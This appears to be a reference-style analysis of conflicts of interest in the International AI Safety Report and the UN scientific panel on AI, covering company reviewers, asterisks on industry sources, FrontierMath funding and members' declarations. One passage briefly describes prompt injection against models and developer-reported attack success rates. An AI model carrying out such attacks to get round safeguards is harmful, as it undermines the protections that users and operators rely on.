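The lists record some job changes. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) notes that Pascale Fung, a senior adviser, contributed before taking up a role at Meta, and that Paul Christiano contributed before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute. The January 2025 edition repeats the note about Fung. The note discloses the tie, but not when she began discussing the job or which drafts she had commented on by then. Under a rule like the European Medicines Agency's, she would have had to stop work as soon as she intended to take the job.

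An affiliation also doesn't show a contributor's grants, shares, consultancies or past employment. Geoffrey Hinton is listed under the University of Toronto, although he worked at Google until May 2023. Under WHO's four-year rule, he would have had to declare that job when he advised on the 2026 edition. Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI and has done so since, so it is hard to argue that the job softened his advice. Most contributors are less famous, and readers cannot make the same judgement about them without a declaration.

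Payments to a contributor's employer can also matter. The chart in Bengio's note on o3 includes scores on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. Two members of the 2025 writing group, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, were listed under Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, as Epoch AI has acknowledged. The chart's caption names both organisations among its sources but does not mention the funding. This does not make the scores wrong, and Bengio signed the note himself, but a reader would expect a rule about contributors' interests to require that such a connection be disclosed.

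The rules may be out of date. Paragraph 14 calls for a review and update before any further reports. Paragraph 15 limits the detailed procedures, including the chair's final say on wording and the panel members' right to record a dissent, to the interim report and the first full edition. The 2026 edition briefly describes a process that broadly matches the old procedures, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the page that hosts the rules, has no new version of those written guarantees. The only change it records since February 2024 is a new list of panel members in July 2025.

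### Which companies reviewed the report

The report has listed more companies with each publication.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies listed as reviewers | None | 14 | 18 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Chinese developers | None | Zhipu.ai | None |
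| Civil society organisations listed as reviewers | None, though four received thanks for comments | 19 | 30 |
| US nominee on the advisory panel | Yes | Yes | No |

The 18 companies in 2026 include the five large American developers, IBM, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean companies Naver and LG AI Research, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. They also include the consultancy Deloitte, the Rwandan language-technology company Digital Umuganda, and Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models. Many of these companies have little to fear from rules aimed at the most capable models, so the total of 18 overstates how many frontier developers took part.

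The list leaves out several important developers, including xAI, Amazon, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Bengio and colleagues do not explain how they chose the companies, and a missing name could mean that the secretariat did not ask, that the company declined, or that it received a draft and sent nothing back. xAI, for example, may have given up a chance to influence the text, or its competitors may have had a chance that it was never offered.

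The absence of Chinese developers from the review could affect accuracy. Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the 2026 edition devotes a section to such models. Reviewers are more likely to catch errors about an American developer's models than errors about DeepSeek's. American developers also have more opportunities to press for more favorable wording about themselves.

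The companies do not all want the same text. Hugging Face's business depends on the availability of open-weight models, while a developer that sells access to closed models could benefit from restrictions on them. Reviewers with opposed interests may expose each other's self-serving arguments, provided that the writers notice who gains from each suggestion. This is less likely on a question such as whether voluntary safety commitments work, because most developers would like the answer to be yes.

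Civil society reviewers outnumber companies by 30 to 18, but one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. Five other organisations on the civil society list each employ one of the report's writers: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. No company on the industry list employs any of the writers. The organisations closest to the drafting are therefore think tanks and research institutes, and a company could reasonably complain of being outnumbered.

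### Reviewers without affiliations and executives on the panel

The 2026 edition also thanks 71 "informal reviewers" by name, without their affiliations. Some of them have senior jobs at AI companies. James Manyika is one of Google's top executives, Allan Dafoe leads work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and Kush Varshney is a researcher at IBM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, which does not appear among the industry reviewers. Specialists will recognise these names, but a civil servant probably won't, and can't tell from the acknowledgements which reviewer is a Google executive and which is a psychologist at Cambridge.

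The report may have left out the informal reviewers' affiliations for innocent reasons. A reviewer may have commented on two pages as a favour, and many people on the list have nothing to do with AI companies. But printing the 71 affiliations would take about half a page, and it would show whether anyone from Google DeepMind, which is already on the industry list, also reviewed the draft informally.

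Governments sometimes nominate company executives to the advisory panel. The UK government's July 2025 member list for the *International AI Safety Report* names Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, as Japan's nominee and José Ramón López Portillo, LobsterTel's managing director, as Mexico's. Kitano had held his seat since the first panel in February 2024. The January 2025 edition of the report also listed Dominic Vincent Ligot of the company CirroLytix for the Philippines.

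None of these companies is a frontier developer. Sony's interests may even conflict with those of the developers, since it owns a large music catalogue that AI companies might want for training. But an executive on the panel has more formal standing than any company on the industry list. He can attend the meetings, see the near-final version and record a dissent. The 2024 principles leave nominations to each country and do not exclude people with commercial interests. WHO, by contrast, does not let company representatives take part in preparing its advice.

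The member list gives South Korea's member the same ministerial title as Nigeria's member, evidently by mistake. The January 2025 edition lists the South Korean member as a professor at Seoul National University. The 2026 edition names only the countries and organisations on the panel and refers readers to the report's website for the individuals.

The United States had a nominee from its Department of Commerce in July 2025 but does not appear in the 2026 edition's list of countries. Most of the largest developers on the industry list are American. With no US government representative listed, these companies were the most prominent American institutions outside academia and think tanks to review that edition's consolidated draft.

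### Criticism of the writers, the funding and the scope

People who think that fears of advanced AI are exaggerated can object to how the team is chosen. Bengio has warned publicly about catastrophic risks for years, and the 2024 rules let him choose the writers and senior advisers. Several writers work at organisations founded to reduce such risks. Bengio also helps to lead LawZero, a non-profit he set up to develop safer kinds of AI, and he co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. WHO might treat his post at LawZero as an interest to manage, because LawZero justifies its work by claiming that today's methods are dangerous.

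The mix of views among the contributors is a partial answer. Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, have argued at length that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. They served alongside Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. The IPCC also handles strongly held views by including people who disagree. The 2026 edition also lists LawZero next to Bengio's name. But balance among the advisers is only a limited safeguard when the head of the team can overrule them.

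If the chair and many of the writers lean towards concern, as this criticism holds, comments from developers may correct a bias as well as introduce one. Ireland's representative found the interim report excessively negative, and that report listed no company reviewers. Comparing it with the full edition, which 14 companies reviewed, would show little about the companies' effect, because the writers made many other changes in the eight months between the two. They added evidence, reorganised the text for policymakers and expanded the discussion of open-weight models, all of which Bengio presents as improvements in rigour and usefulness.

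The report's dependence on the British government is a separate concern. The government commissioned the report, provides most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. The secretariat gathers the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the chair on whom to recruit, so officials could influence the text without giving an order. They also have reasons to care about its content. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the UK's minister for AI hopes the report will build trust, enable adoption and help AI deliver prosperity. The AI Security Institute needs developers to cooperate when it tests their models.

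Bengio writes in the forewords to the first two publications that the UK government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. Public funding also means that the report does not need money from AI developers. But Bengio's assurance is only about the government. It does not cover companies that influence the text through review, or an institute that is reluctant to annoy the companies it works with. The UK has said it will provide the secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a permanent international home. Pouget and colleagues considered three possible hosts: the network of national AI institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. They judged that the council had less geopolitical baggage but weaker funding, so moving the report there could reduce its dependence on one government but make outside money more tempting.

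Pouget and colleagues also criticised the UK for setting the procedures unilaterally and giving the chair full editorial control. The government says the chair and the panel agreed the principles. But it announced both the panel and the principles on the same day, which suggests that members had little time to shape them, although they may have seen drafts beforehand. One of the critics, Kwan Yee Ng, was a writer of the interim report, and another, Scott Singer, joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. Pouget and colleagues described the limitations as inevitable compromises for a new and urgent project.

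They also complained that the interim report covered only advanced general-purpose AI, which left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, and that it concentrated on risks even though many countries care at least as much about benefits. It also had no way to use confidential company data or receive public comments. Relying on published sources limits what the report can find out, but it helps protect the report's independence, because a developer cannot win gentler treatment by offering the writers private test results that they cannot use.

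The second edition narrowed the scope further, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped the first edition's sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. This removed some material that was awkward for developers, who currently face lawsuits and regulators over copyright and privacy. Bengio says that he made the change after extensive consultation, though he doesn't name the people he consulted, and that the narrower report complements the UN panel's broader one. The remaining topics, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, are also awkward for the companies, since they could justify much stricter regulation than a copyright dispute would. The change therefore seems more likely to reflect the founders' preference for frontier risks than a favour to industry. Published comments on the proposed scope would have made this easier to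 confirm.

### A more open way to handle company objections

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, includes company comments as a visible part of the work. It scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, such as where the training data came from. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question, which makes it easier to see what a company is disputing. Three of the index's researchers, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Nestor Maslej, also wrote for the 2026 safety report.

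For the first edition of the index, in October 2023, the researchers scored ten companies using public information. Before publication, they sent each company its provisional scores and invited it to contest them. Most did, and their scores rose by only about a point out of 100 on average. The final average score was 37.

The researchers gave companies a larger role in May 2024. They asked 19 developers to submit reports on their own practices, and 14 agreed. The researchers scored the reports, let the companies respond to the scores and published the information behind them. The average score rose to 58. Much of the increase came from facts that companies had not previously disclosed, so their involvement improved the evidence as well as their scores. The average probably also rose because companies with little to show could decline to take part.

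In the latest edition, from December 2025, the researchers compiled the information themselves when a developer did not supply a report, so a company could no longer avoid a score by staying silent. The average score fell to about 40, but this does not measure a change in the same companies' behaviour, because that edition used revised indicators and added companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Readers can compare what a company disclosed with the score it received, which helps them judge whether the scoring was independent.

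The safety report could not copy this method exactly. It is fairly clear whether a developer has disclosed its energy use, but a company can argue indefinitely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Engineers might also be less candid if they expected their comments to be published, and company lawyers would want to read the comments first. The writers could reduce these problems by removing trade secrets and publishing the comments only after the report is final, under the company's name instead of the employee's. Readers would then at least know which sentences Google DeepMind or OpenAI had asked the writers to change.

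## The International AI Safety Report: marking sources from AI companies

The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk on sources that come from AI companies or mostly from their staff. Readers cannot see the companies' comments on the drafts, so the asterisk is their main guide to company material in the published text. It nearly always appears on developers' documents about their own models. But it is missing from many journal and conference papers by company researchers, and it doesn't cover company funding.

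### The rule and its versions

The current rule appears at the top of the reference list in the 2026 edition. A paper gets an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it, or if "more than half of the authors" are affiliated with such a company. Bengio and colleagues call these papers "industry-affiliated references". The asterisk appears beside the source's number in both the text and the list, so readers can identify these papers without checking the list.

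The first full edition, in January 2025, used a slightly different test. Bengio applied the asterisk to reports from for-profit AI companies and to preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) if at least 50% of their authors worked for such a company. Two shorter updates followed before the second edition. The first, in October 2025, covered new AI capabilities and kept both the 50% threshold and the restriction to preprints.

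Under the 2026 wording, papers with exactly half their authors from companies no longer get an asterisk, and papers in journals and conference proceedings can now get one. The invented examples below each have ten authors.

| Invented source | 2025 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, five company authors | Asterisk | No asterisk |
| Preprint, six company authors | Asterisk | Asterisk |
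| Journal article, six company authors | No asterisk | Asterisk |
| Preprint, five company authors and a professor who also works part-time for the company | Asterisk | Asterisk only if the professor counts as a company author |
| Report published by a company, one company author | Asterisk | Asterisk |

Neither version explains how to count someone with two jobs. In January 2025, Bengio told readers that the classification relied on the affiliations printed in each publication, so a professor who also worked for an AI company but listed only a university would not have counted as affiliated with the company. The 2026 rule doesn't specify a basis for the classification.

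The new threshold makes little difference, because it affects only papers whose authors are split exactly in half. Including peer-reviewed papers could have mattered much more, but the 2026 list does not seem to reflect that change. It contains two versions of the paper on R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Consistent with the 2025 rule, the preprint has an asterisk and the version in *Nature* has none, although both entries begin with the same 16 authors in a slightly different order.

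*Nature* had outside experts check the article before publication, which is a reasonable argument for treating the two versions differently. But peer review doesn't remove a company's interest in the result, and sponsored drug trials appear in peer-reviewed journals too.

The 2026 edition also dropped Bengio's January 2025 warning that the asterisks were "for informational purposes only" and not exhaustive. Without that warning, and with a formal name for the marked sources, a reader could easily assume that every unmarked source is independent of AI companies.

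### Real entries

The rule is easy to apply to most company documents. The 2026 list has asterisks on Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's for GPT-5. In a system card, a developer describes a model, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Developers publish their own system cards, so there is no need to count authors.

The paper on GLM-4.5 also has an asterisk. Its author is a "GLM-4.5 Team" from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, followed by many names. Counting these authors would be laborious, and some may belong to both institutions, but the asterisk is sensible because the paper presents Zhipu's own product.

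The first entry in the list, a paper on the Apertus language models, has no asterisk. Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, so the paper meets neither criterion for one. Still, its authors are describing a model they built, and they presumably want it to look good. The asterisk identifies commercial publishers and employers, but not authors who are judging their own work.

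Compilers also have to decide what an AI company is. The 2026 list has asterisks on two reports by the consultancy McKinsey, one about semiconductor manufacturing. A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, another firm that sells advice on AI, has no asterisk. The university's involvement may explain the difference, but the rule includes no guidance on joint publications.

The asterisks are sometimes inconsistent. Google DeepMind's web page about Genie 3, a system that generates interactive virtual worlds, has no asterisk in the October 2025 update but has one in the 2026 edition. The second update, on safeguards, marks Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an asterisk in the text but not in the list. The January 2025 list also mistakenly puts an asterisk on a definition of open-source AI by the Open Source Initiative, which is a non-profit.

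### How much of the evidence comes from companies

By this reference's count, 97 (28%) of the first 343 entries in the 2026 list have an asterisk. These entries cover the opening chapter on what general-purpose AI is and can do, the section on AI-generated content and crime, and the start of the section on manipulation.

The share of sources marked with an asterisk varies with the subject. In the opening chapter, 92 of 281 sources (33%) have one. In the section on AI-generated content and crime, only 4 of 54 do (7%). The section boundaries in the source list are inferred from the sources' titles. Sources also appear to be numbered in the order the text first cites them, so a later section can cite company sources from an earlier one without adding to its own count.

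This difference is unsurprising. The first 22 entries mostly identify particular models and products, and 20 of them have an asterisk. Only OpenAI, for example, can describe in detail how it built and tested GPT-5. Deepfakes and fraud leave evidence outside the companies, so the sources on them include warnings from the FBI, a report from the EU's police agency, surveys of victims, and experiments on whether people can recognise a fake voice.

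Correcting the asterisks would widen the gap. Two of the four asterisks in the section on AI-generated content and crime look like mistakes. One marks a deepfake survey by four researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, including Helen Margetts, who is also a senior adviser to the safety report. The other marks a study by academics in California and Pittsburgh of how to remove the invisible watermarks that identify AI-generated images. Without these two, the section has two company sources out of 54, both from Google.

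In the opening chapter, by contrast, at least ten of the 189 unmarked sources should have been marked, because they are peer-reviewed papers written mostly by company researchers. They include the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions. Counting these ten would raise the chapter's share of company sources to 36%.

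These percentages do not measure how far the report's conclusions depend on companies. The report may cite a company page only to show that a product exists, or it may rest an important safety claim on a single system card. Both citations count equally, although a biased source would do far more damage in the second case.

### FrontierMath and other ties that an author count cannot reveal

Epoch AI published its FrontierMath problems in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Around the same time, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

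The funding attracted wide attention in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI complained publicly that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that the organisation should have negotiated harder for openness. He also said OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI had kept some back for checking, and OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the rest.

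None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, but Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems for the December score. Still, anyone who read about the December score deserved to know that OpenAI had funded the test and seen most of the answers.

Readers could not have learned from the asterisk that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, because no company published the paper and its authors came from Epoch AI and universities. Even a rule that marked company funding would have failed in November 2024, when the paper did not disclose it. The rule would have worked by late January 2025, after the funding had become public. Bengio must have still been working then on the note in which he presented o3's FrontierMath score, since it also mentions DeepSeek's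 R1, which came out on 20 January.

A year later, the entry for FrontierMath in the 2026 list has neither an asterisk nor a comment. At least 20 of the 281 sources in the opening chapter come from Epoch AI, more than from OpenAI, and none of Epoch AI's has an asterisk. OpenAI's payment for one benchmark doesn't discredit Epoch AI's estimates of how much electricity data centres use, but readers who want to take the payment into account have to learn about it elsewhere.

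A majority rule also treats a paper with several influential company authors like one with none. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper about how governments could regulate AI through the chips it needs, has no asterisk in the 2026 list. Its first author, Girish Sastry, worked at OpenAI at the time, as did Miles Brundage, another of the leading authors. Most of the others worked at universities and research institutes. OpenAI buys enormous numbers of chips and such rules would affect it directly, so readers might well want to know that its employees helped write the paper.

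Sastry has since left OpenAI, and both full editions of the safety report list him among the writers as independent. An author count treats former employees as outsiders once they change their affiliation, even if they still own shares in the company. It would also miss a professor who has invested in a developer but never worked for one.

Free access to models can also discourage criticism, but it is harder to classify. A university team may need a developer's permission to study an unreleased model, or free credits to run thousands of tests on a released one. Putting an asterisk on every study that used such help would mark so much of the research on advanced AI that readers would learn little from it.

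The majority rule is quick to apply. The January 2025 edition cites more than 1,300 sources, and a small team can check printed affiliations much faster than it can investigate shareholdings. Lowering the threshold to a single company author would mark the paper on chips, but it would also mark a study by 20 academics and one company intern. Separate symbols for company authors and company funding would be more informative. The compilers could find the funding in each paper's acknowledgements, though they would miss any ties the authors had left out.

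### Whether the text gives company sources less weight

In the running text, the asterisk is usually only a label. The published rules do not tell the writers to discount a marked source or seek independent confirmation. Marked and unmarked sources often support the same statement. For example, Bengio writes in the first edition that "a number of experts have warned" about AI agents that pass for humans online, and cites one source with an asterisk and one without. Readers can see that one source has a company connection, but not whether the two agree on every point or whether the writers trusted one more.

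The October 2025 update reports that the best models could answer about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, up from less than 5% for models released in early 2024. The Center for AI Safety created the test with the company Scale AI, and Bengio marks it with an asterisk. The same paragraph cites an analysis by FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, which estimated that about 30% of the test's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. But the paragraph uses the analysis only to support the general point that AI tests have shortcomings, so a reader would have to look up the reference to learn that the estimate was about this test. A sentence telling readers this would have been more useful than the asterisk.

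Sometimes the writers warn readers in the text itself. In the November 2025 update, Bengio discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model instructions designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate of these attacks has been falling slightly, "as reported by AI developers", although attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. The attribution is helpful because the first finding, unlike the second, flatters developers.

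However, the summary at the front of the update leaves out the attribution and states only that success rates declined. It also omits the reference numbers and their asterisks, so a minister who reads only that page would not learn that the trend comes from company reports.

The attribution in the main text is also rather vague and gives the impression that each developer reported on its own models. According to the chart's caption, the figures come from a paper on a public competition to attack AI systems, as cited in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chart compares that model with models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so Anthropic chose to publish a comparison with its competitors. The numbers may be accurate, but a company is more likely to publish a comparison in which it does well.

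Bengio and colleagues handle one such case better in the 2026 edition. In their summary of developments since the first edition, they write that "security analyses by AI companies" indicate that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Readers can see where the evidence comes from, even though the summary has no asterisks.

A company's claim can also appear in the report without an asterisk when the source cited is a news article. The October 2025 update states that several AI models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and cites an article in *Nature*, which has no asterisk because a journalist wrote it. The results came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The contest's organisers graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI found its own graders, so Google DeepMind's claim had more independent support. The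 2026 list also includes Google DeepMind's own announcement, with an asterisk.

The asterisk also doesn't tell readers which conclusions would benefit the company. Some of the most sceptical evidence in the October 2025 update comes from Apple. Its researchers found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, fail completely above a certain level of difficulty. In another study, they found that rewording the questions could lower models' scores by as much as 65%. Both papers have an asterisk, just like a system card in which OpenAI praises its own model. But Apple sells phones and computers and was widely seen as lagging behind in AI, so it had less to lose from the finding than OpenAI did. The update calls the first paper "one study" without naming Apple, which would have let readers consider the company's interests.

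## The UN scientific panel and joint papers: company employees as authors

Six of the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI work for companies, three of them for large AI developers. Companies could comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, but the UN panel has company employees among its authors. They have promised not to take instructions from anyone, including their employers. The panel has not published their declarations of interests or any rule about when they must step aside.

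### How the UN chose its experts

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which also established a yearly meeting of governments on AI. The panel must produce one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and may add shorter briefs. Its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", so they speak for themselves and not for a government or an employer.

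An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres said two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, Inquirer Plus reported. He then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them as a single list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

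In the UN's summary of that meeting, only Ukraine objected to an individual nominee. Its representative said that Russia's nominee helped to manage a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest". No speaker in the summary objected to the nominees from Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft. The United States called the whole panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United Kingdom supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

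The resolution requires candidates to make a "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest" when nominated and to keep it up to date if appointed. These can include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect a person's impartiality or independence. But the resolution does not specify who assesses the disclosures or what happens when a conflict is serious, and it does not require the disclosures to be published.

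A draft from earlier in the negotiations (UN, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered actual, potential and perceived conflicts. The next draft (UN, 2025) made disclosure compulsory and dropped those three adjectives. The final text still covers potential conflicts, since it includes interests that "may" affect impartiality, but it makes it easier for scientists to leave out perceived ones. A company scientist who is certain that his shares don't affect his judgement could honestly conclude that he has nothing to disclose, even if most outsiders would disagree.

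No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The affiliation limit prevents Google, for example, from filling five seats, but it doesn't limit the industry as a whole, since 20 companies with two employees each could fill the entire panel. The nationality limit does little to restrict American companies, since the four members who work for large American technology companies are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. The two members listed under the United States are both academics.

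Governments had intended to do more. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that governments widely agreed on the need to protect the panel from big technology companies. They disagreed about how much influence governments should have. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's leaders to write and apply its rules. At the IPCC, the member governments decide the conflict-of-interest rules.

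The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended an industry advisory council of large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI, with a second council for civil society. Working groups could also have included up to three specialists with ties to industry. Company employees could then have explained new developments and helped with particular topics without being authors of the whole report. The resolution includes neither council, though the panel may consult outside experts informally.

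### Who works for a company

The United Nations publishes a short biography of each panel member. Six of the biographies list a current job at a company that develops or sells AI.

| Member | Listed under | Job | Employer's position in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | Frontier developer |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta | Large AI developer |
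| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | Large AI developer and part-owner of OpenAI |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce, also a professor at Stanford | Sells AI tools to businesses |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank | State-owned bank with its own language models |
| Román Orús | Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, also a professor of physics | Sells software that makes AI models smaller |

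Oweke counts four members with primary posts at big American technology firms, which matches the first four rows. Their jobs differ. Tadesse's lab works with governments, non-profits and universities, whereas Nickel leads research on alignment and on the democratic governance of frontier AI, which is much closer to what the panel has to judge. But all four depend on their employers for a salary, and probably for shares or bonuses too.

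Other members have founded companies. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese group that develops the Qwen models, and has been director of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since July 2023. His biography does not show whether he still owns Alibaba shares. If he does, he may have more money at stake than any of the six employees. Otherwise, his tie is a former job, which WHO would stop counting after four years.

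Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS, which advises governments and international organisations. Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner at Ghamut, an AI services firm. Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski are academics who have each co-founded a company. None of these firms competes with Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A founder of a small AI company might gain from a report that criticised the dominance of a few American firms, so these ties could bias the panel against those firms.

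The biographies are too short to replace declarations of interests. Those of Carlos Coello Coello and Haitao Song don't list an employer, and the professors' entries don't list consultancies, company grants or free access to models. At least six members therefore have a current tie to an AI company, and the true number could be much higher.

A rule like the European Medicines Agency's, applied to AI companies, would have excluded all six. The panel would have lost some useful knowledge, because a developer's employees know which published results their colleagues consider out of date. But the panel could have heard them as expert witnesses, as the agency sometimes does, and it has not explained why it gave them a larger role.

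### The panel's claims to independence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, less than four months after the panel's first meeting. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. In the press release, the UN (2026) described the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". This goes further than the resolution, which only required them to serve in a personal capacity. A Meta employee can serve on a UN panel in a personal capacity without being independent of Meta in the ordinary sense.

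The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says its members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work "from any Government or other source". This would forbid Google from telling Barral to remove a paragraph, and her from asking what Google wanted. It would not help if she softened the paragraph on her own initiative because she knew how her colleagues would react.

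The panel also says that it "exercised full discretion" over the report's content, which seems well founded as a claim about outside control. According to the panel's FAQ, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and its secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report. They answered to the panel on the substance and wording of the text, and to the university on administrative matters. They also had to share their work with the secretariat, so UN officials could see drafts but had no authority over them.

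The arrangement for these three does not mention the nine rapporteurs, who came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. Some of these bodies have their own AI policies and compete for AI funding and mandates, as Oweke describes. The rule for drafting staff, like the panel's other safeguards, protects the members from the UN. Discretion over a report's content does not protect the report from company influence when some of the people with that discretion are company employees.

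How much the six could influence the text depends on how the panel settles disagreements, which it has not explained. The report expresses a "broad consensus", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Six of the 40 members could not win a vote on their own, but under a consensus rule a determined minority can often get a sentence weakened. The report's opening pages list all 40 names together without showing who drafted which passage, so readers cannot tell whether Nickel worked on the parts about frontier models or only on agriculture.

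The report names the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. The secretariat thanks them for money and help in kind, and says that without them the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". In its resolution, the General Assembly told the UN to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged donations, including from the private sector, as long as they were made public. OpenAI could therefore pay for part of the panel's work without breaking the resolution, though no AI developer appears among the donors so far.

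The Omidyar donation may still tie the panel indirectly to an AI company. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment group of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a *Guardian* disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, in an article criticising the newspaper. The panel's list of donors doesn't show how much the Omidyar Network Fund gave, on what terms, or whether it has an interest in those shares, which a short note could have clarified. If it does have an interest, the panel has taken money from an investor in a company whose models it assesses.

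### Checking the critics' case

Tucker and colleagues, of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, published their critique a week after the report came out. They are right in their main complaint that the panel has not published individual declarations, the amounts or conditions of donations, or recusal rules, although it has named its members and donors. They stress that these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel, and that they do not doubt the integrity of its prominent members.

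Some of their other criticisms are less convincing. They say it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's findings through the kind of approval they give the IPCC's summaries. But the FAQ rules out UN approval, and resolution 79/325 gives governments no power over the text. They also present "no member endorses every point" as a quotation from the report, but the actual disclaimer is milder and would be true even if all 40 members agreed with every word.

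The misquotation doesn't affect their larger point. The panel's mandate is to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, and Tucker and colleagues think it smoothed over the differences. They want it to present competing views and state its confidence in each. They also ask for meeting summaries, records of the evidence it received and its replies to expert comments. These would be particularly useful for a panel that includes company employees, because readers could see whether those members tended to argue for the same changes.

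Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of inconsistency, because it warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems but relies heavily on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" for its claims about AI's capabilities. One of their examples is an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. That range matches measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests models itself. METR works with developers to get early access to models, so "developer-adjacent" may be fair, but its measurements are not a company's assessment of its own product.

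flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* gives a stronger example. According to the post, the report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities relies on three sources for its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model. Two are Anthropic web pages, and the third is by Mozilla, which took part in Glasswing, an Anthropic project involving the model. The blogger calls these sources an "entirely closed circle" of self-interested documents and dismisses them as marketing. Mozilla's account has some value because Mozilla is a separate organisation with its own reputation to protect, but it is not an independent check on Anthropic's claims, since Mozilla was a partner that received access from Anthropic.

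By this reference's count, at least 12 of the last 85 entries in the report's 386-entry source list come directly from AI developers. Eleven of the 12 describe particular models, such as Meta's LLaMA and DeepSeek's R1, and the other is Anthropic's account of a cyber-espionage campaign that used its AI. Most of the 85 are about children, mental health and translation, where academics and public bodies produce much of the evidence. None has a mark like the asterisk the International AI Safety Report uses for company sources, so readers have to recognise those sources by name.

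Two of the 12 sources come from companies that employ panel members: Meta's paper on LLaMA and a page about GigaChat, a language model from the Sberbank group, where Neznamov works. They probably serve as examples of models from different countries, and Russia has few to choose from. Still, the panel has no published rule on whether members may propose their employer's product as an example, or must tell the others when they do.

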